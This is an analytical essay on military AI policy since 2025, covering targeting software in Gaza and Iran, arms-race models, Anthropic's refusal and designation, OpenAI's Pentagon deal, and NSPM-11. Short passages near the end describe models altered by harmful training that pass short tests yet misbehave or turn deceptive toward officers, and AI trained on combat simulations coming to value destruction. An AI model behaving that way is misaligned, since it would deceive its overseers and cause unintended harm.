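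Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. According to the same story, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they can use AI. The requirement for human approval therefore depends largely on policy, such as Directive 3000.09, which the executive branch can change by itself. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can verify it.

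### Perimeter, a transfer of control

Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter, reduced human control in a different way. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers later said that leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. Soviet planners had considered a version without a crew but rejected it.

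Perimeter changed who would decide whether to retaliate if the Soviet leaders were dead. It didn't give anyone harsher goals or add a new kind of attack, since Soviet forces were already prepared to retaliate. It arguably didn't remove a safeguard either, because the leaders gave their approval in advance and the crew still had to act. Perimeter may even have made restraint easier, since leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning of attack was real without risking their ability to retaliate. But Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could do little to deter the American government.

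### In the Moment and the adjustment of values

In the Moment, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the closest known military program to one that adjusts an AI's values. It studies decisions on which even experts disagree, such as which casualties to treat when there aren't enough medics. Researchers identify traits that shape how trusted people decide, including risk tolerance and how strictly they follow rules. They then tune an AI to match those traits, score how closely its choices agree with those people's, and test whether experts would be willing to delegate decisions to it.

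DARPA (2022) planned two years of work on triage by small units, then 18 months on mass-casualty disasters. Kitware, a contractor that worked on triage, instead describes the second phase as cybersecurity work in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). Another contractor, RTX, wanted to adjust an AI's risk tolerance, attention to process and willingness to change plans to suit its users, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*.

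The program aims to bring an AI closer to a trusted person's judgment, which is the opposite of giving it aggressive preferences. But developers could use the same method to match an AI to a reckless officer. Treating obedience to rules as an adjustable trait could also weaken a limit, since an AI that follows rules only as strictly as a particular officer does would break them when that officer would.

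No public record describes a military program designed to make an AI prefer harsher outcomes than the state running the program does, though a secret one could exist.

### Commanders' orders and the AI's effect

In Gaza, the looser rules and the AI tools made each other more useful. Officers usually found low-ranking fighters at home with their families, so under the old limits they could not have struck many of the people Lavender marked. Without such software, they would have struggled to find enough targets to use the new rules so widely, because they went through much of the prewar list of vetted targets within days.

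A proper test would vary the limits and the software separately. Israel's wars provide a rough example of each combination.

| | Stricter limits | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly human research | Gaza war of 2014 | Strikes on senior Hamas commanders from October 2023 |
| AI tools in use | Gaza fighting of May 2021 | Strikes on low-ranking fighters in late 2023 |

The strikes on senior commanders suggest that orders alone can lead to very high death tolls. Intelligence units had more time to research these targets, and senior generals or politicians approved the most dangerous attacks. Airwars estimated that the strike on one commander, Ibrahim Biari, killed at least 125 other people. In May 2021, Israel already had AI targeting tools but bombed much more slowly than it did in the war that began in 2023. But the two wars also differed in their aims, their length and the use of ground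 troops, and the AI tools may have improved between them.

One officer's account comes closer to isolating the effect of a limit. He told +972 Magazine that after the first week of the war, the number of civilians he was allowed to kill alongside a junior militant fell from 15 to five. This made attacks much harder, because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was home. The number later rose again. The targets and the personnel were much the same throughout, so the limit itself probably prevented some strikes. However, this is one man's recollection, and the orders the Times describes don't include such an early reduction.

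Commanders' preferences may have changed too. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 described a mood of revenge, and five senior officers told the Times that the prevailing attitude was to attack without restraint. An officer who wants revenge will probably use more of a 20-civilian allowance than one who doesn't. Some of the harm that seems to come from looser limits may therefore come from people's aggressive preferences. One officer saw the software as a safeguard against this, because he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

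American operations in Iran provide even less basis for comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 strikes there. Too few strikes were planned without Maven to calculate whether it made errors like the one in Minab more or less common.

Detailed records could help if they showed which strikes began with a software suggestion, what the officers checked, which limits applied and how many civilians died. But 11 Israeli officers told Kingsley's team that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, and the Pentagon stopped funding its civilian-harm database before it came into use.

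## How competition wears limits away: models and the record since 2025

Israel changed its rules within hours of an attack. Limits can also wear away in peacetime, when a government fears that a rival will field better weapons first or a company fears that a competitor will take its contract. Theorists modeled this kind of race more than a decade ago, and their models can now be compared with a detailed public record of American policy since 2025.

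### A race between laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

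Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In an example with two teams and an enmity of 1, neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, only that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of ending up with a working AI. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins about 60% of the time and gets a working AI about 54% of the time. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach 0.5. Below that level, the added risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning. When both teams are at 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team gets a working AI only 25% of the time.

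The general formula comes from the same comparison. Let n be the number of teams and let skill range from 0 to µ. If every team has safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cost is an added chance of disaster when the team wins, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

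s = µ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table shows this chance for µ = 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

A larger µ makes skill more important compared with cutting corners, which lowers the danger.

Knowing more about rivals can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5, that chance is 25% if nobody knows anyone's skill, 50% if each team knows only its own, and 52% if each also knows the other's. When both skills are known, a team that leads by 0.3 can keep a safety level of at most 0.3, because at a higher level the other team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The danger is therefore greatest when the top two teams are close.

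Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, a race in which each team knows every team's skill can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. Extra teams can also make a race safer if skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely win against many others.

The model applies to removed safeguards but not to aggressive preferences, because its teams give up caution without building an AI with harsher goals than their own. It fits a safeguard like human approval, which slows every attack. It fits a check on target data less well, because that check also helps missiles hit the right building. Militaries can also usually catch up after coming second, whereas the race in the model happens only once.

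### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the earlier model the risk was highest when the two were level.

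Making a dangerous technology safer can also backfire, because a state may then deploy a version it would previously have considered too risky. For example, a military might respond to better target recognition by dropping human approval sooner, which would cancel some or all of the safety gained from the better software.

According to Stafford and colleagues, President Eisenhower made this trade between readiness and safety when he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications couldn't delay them. He knew the order made an unintended nuclear war more likely. He kept it secret, so he probably meant it to help win a war rather than deter one. Competition led him to remove a safeguard, but he didn't give anyone harsher goals.

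### Google's pledge and the January memorandum

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, one of the best-known limits set by a vendor, lasted less than seven years. Google made the promise in 2018, after its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It also decided not to renew the Maven contract, and the Pentagon continued the program with other companies, including Palantir.

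Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote on the company's blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Google also had a commercial reason. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Google signed one of four Pentagon contracts for AI prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. The others went to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

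On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary official name. He called military AI a race and asked his subordinates to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend. Hegseth therefore accepted a greater chance of getting the goals wrong, though he didn't ask for harsher ones.

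Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, through new projects, more computing power and wider access to data, but a few of its orders remove limits. The department must use models free of usage policies that restrict lawful military applications, and officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its reviews of autonomous weapons, although the memorandum doesn't mention the directive.

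Hegseth also wanted vendors to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. That leaves little time for testing. The altered models that Domingues and colleagues studied could pass a short set of questions and still misbehave in other ways. A hurried evaluation might miss similar faults in a new release.

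According to the memorandum, the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be cautious without losing its lead. Hegseth's policy fits the model only if he thinks that the lead is small, or that losing it would be almost as bad as a disaster.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers when Hegseth issued the memorandum. It still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26.

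On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Governments usually reserve such labels for foreign adversaries. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026), the designation effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more than its $200 million contract.

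The two prohibitions were narrow. On February 28, two days after the refusal, Claude was ranking targets for American strikes on Iran, though people still had to approve the strikes. The dispute was about whether the military could someday drop the requirement for human approval, and about domestic surveillance.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. In the summer, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and found the Pentagon's conduct retaliatory. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by a 2018 law on procurement security.

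The San Francisco ruling concerned a separate designation, so the two decisions can formally coexist. But 17 former senior officials, including two former national security advisers, argue in a brief that the Washington decision is the one that matters, because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations and its ruling therefore applies nationwide.

Anthropic petitioned the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The former officials similarly complain that the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification.

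The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20. Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Even if Anthropic wins its case, its limits won't necessarily apply to the military's AI. A court can stop the government from punishing a company for its terms, but the Pentagon can still buy AI from another company.

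### OpenAI's deal and the clause on refusals

The Pentagon had another vendor the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks that day, February 27, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said it had secured red lines on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans. The Intercept objects that the wording permits any use the government considers legal. Both could be right if the red lines prohibit only what the government already considers illegal.

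Another part of the deal is in dispute. Through a public-records lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of the first document with the same number.

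OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI.

But the government's account has changed. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral party, but it published both denials.

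OpenAI's explanation implies that the department asked for minimal refusals, so the evidence that the department asked is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI agreed. The department's aim is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But public models refused many legitimate questions in the veterans' benchmark, and a military could ask for fewer refusals just to fix that. A contract that specified which requests the model should still refuse would make the department's aim clear.

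### Elected authority and the law

In the June memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House bases its main argument against limits set by vendors on public trust in the military. It traces that trust to an unbroken chain of command that runs from elections, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission. AI company executives are outside that chain because they are not elected and generals cannot dismiss them. The White House therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI that American forces rely on unless the government knows and approves.

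This argument has some force even for critics of military AI. Khlaaf, who distrusts efforts to reduce refusals, also worries that private corporations make decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility. Vendors may know little about a classified operation, and a military that uses several vendors could end up with incompatible sets of rules.

The argument is much stronger against a company that can switch off a weapon during a battle than against one that refuses in advance to sell its product for a certain use. The first gives a private company power over an operation already under way, while the second lets commanders know what they are buying and look elsewhere. NSPM-11 deals with both, since it also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

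Leaving limits to the law also works only if the law contains them. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever a contract allows. But most of the rules on how commanders may use AI to choose targets are policies the executive branch set for itself. The former officials who support Anthropic argue that the Pentagon has not reconciled its demand for autonomous weapons with its commitment to follow international law when it uses AI. If elected officials should set the limits, that is also a reason for Congress to write them into law.

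NSPM-11 does more than remove safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises responsible use and controllable systems, and the memorandum gives agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI. These tests would move some control from vendors to the government. But the memorandum also revoked President Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

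The update to Directive 3000.09 will show how much control remains. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. NSPM-11 set a deadline of September 3 for the update and requires a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. An annual review gives officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules, but also to tighten them. CSIS, for example, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that finds and strikes targets.

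By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders would struggle to detect a change in practice. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

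The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers he already has. A command with that mission will probably oppose rules that slow it down.

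### Rival states and rival vendors

Competition between states and competition between vendors affect different limits. A state that fears a faster enemy has a reason to loosen the limits it controls, such as human approval, weapons reviews and rules of engagement, while a vendor that fears a more accommodating competitor has a reason to loosen its usage policy and its models' refusals. Either pressure could exist without the other. A government with no foreign rival could still make vendors compete to offer looser terms, and a government with a dangerous rival but only one capable vendor might have to accept that vendor's terms.

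The vendors' position is weak because the Pentagon needs only one of them to agree to drop a limit. Suppose four vendors each have an 80% chance of insisting on the limit, and they decide independently. All four would insist only 41% of the time, so the Pentagon would find a willing vendor 59% of the time. Real vendors don't decide independently. A company that expects a competitor to give in has less reason to refuse, since its sacrifice wouldn't preserve the limit. A public refusal could also encourage others to refuse, but OpenAI signed a day after Anthropic's refusal.

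The buyer also influences the number of competitors. NSPM-11 criticizes earlier administrations for depending on single vendors and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several. This is sensible protection against a supplier failing, but it also weakens the bargaining position of any vendor that wants to keep a limit.

The events of February therefore fit the idea that more competitors mean weaker limits, although the mechanism differs from the race Armstrong and colleagues modeled. Anthropic lost its contract because the customer penalized the precautions themselves, not because they made the company slower. At least one vendor also held out, whereas identical teams in the model would all give in. Companies value their limits differently, and the one that values them most is the most likely to lose the business.

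Pressure from other states is harder to demonstrate. Hegseth's memorandum and Google's blog post both cite a race, but officials and executives may cite one to justify what they wanted to do anyway. The United States was already competing with China in 2024, when the Biden administration still put governance first. AI has improved a great deal since then, which may have given both countries more to gain or lose, but the administration has also changed. NSPM-11 blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents, and Hegseth's memorandum attacks "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. Domestic politics probably explains part of the change in policy.

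Competition between vendors and competition between states also have different remedies. If Congress barred the military from using AI in a certain way, no vendor could win a contract by permitting that use, so competition between vendors would no longer put pressure on that limit. The pressure from China would remain, and American commanders might feel it more. An agreement with China would relieve the pressure between states, but vendors could still compete for contracts by dropping limits.

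### Congress, Beijing and human control

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that people keep authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such rules have no force until both chambers agree on the final bill and the president signs it.

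A statute would still be a stronger limit than the directive. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, and a later administration would need Congress to repeal the rule. But if the law required only "appropriate" human judgment, as the directive does, the executive could keep deciding what "appropriate" means.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific promise on human control that the American and Chinese governments have both put in writing. Neither leader gave up much, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. The promise doesn't cover conventional weapons, and it gives neither side a way to check the other's systems.

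A more ambitious bargain might include an exchange. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each state does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. The United States would also have to share technical knowledge with the adversary it most wants to outpace, which is very unlikely under its current policy.

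American officials justify speed partly by citing what their rivals do. According to NSPM-11, competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the memorandum offers no evidence for this. China's public position is milder, though it would still allow many autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these so narrowly that a weapon somebody could still switch off would not count.

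A vendor can do little to enforce its usage policy once others have the model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an older version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but anyone could download the weights. Within days, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the change, but after the report, a policy against military use seemed to restrict only Americans.

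Researchers outside China know little about which limits its forces apply in practice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of ignorance makes a race safer because no team knows that the race is close. But the teams in the model do know the possible range of skill. A military planner who doesn't know whether a rival requires human approval may assume the worst, which would add to the pressure to remove limits.

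### Why limits go before values

The public record since 2025 contains several decisions to loosen limits, but none to train an AI that prefers harsher outcomes than its government does. This is partly because a defense secretary can remove a usage policy from future contracts with one memorandum, while changing a model's values takes further training. The experiments on altered models suggest that harmful training can also make a model deceptive, possibly toward the military's own officers.

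Limits also have drawbacks that an organization can easily measure. A program office can count refused requests and days of delay, and Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment, but nobody can count the unlawful or foolish attacks that a limit prevented. Making an AI more aggressive wouldn't reduce any of the delays in those reports.

Many limits are also outside the military's control. Judging by the bargaining model, these are the limits most worth removing in advance, and the Pentagon has concentrated on two of them, usage policies and refusals. By contrast, a state that buys an AI to follow its orders has no outside party's values to overrule.

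The argument from elected authority holds that only accountable officials may decide how much force to use. It would count against an AI that wants more force than they do, just as it counts against a vendor with a veto, because both undermine the officials' control. An administration can publicly defend "any lawful use" as obedience to the chain of command, but it would find it much harder to defend software that enjoys fighting.

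Aggressive preferences give a state bargaining leverage only if the adversary knows about them, while a removed safeguard can be useful in war even if the adversary never learns of it. Eisenhower's secret order to his commanders in Europe is an example.

Some of the difference may only reflect what becomes public, since contracts produce documents, lawsuits and leaks, while a classified training run might produce none of these. An AI's values could also become harsher without anyone intending it. Hegseth's memorandum includes a project called Ender's Foundry, which will speed up AI simulations of combat and use the results to develop new systems. If developers train an AI on such simulations and score it mainly on enemy losses, it may learn to value destruction more than its government does.

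NSPM-11 calls for agencies to prioritize research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Better steerability would help a government correct an AI that had become too aggressive by accident. It would also make it easier to build an aggressive AI on purpose, removing one practical reason governments have so far settled for loosening limits instead.
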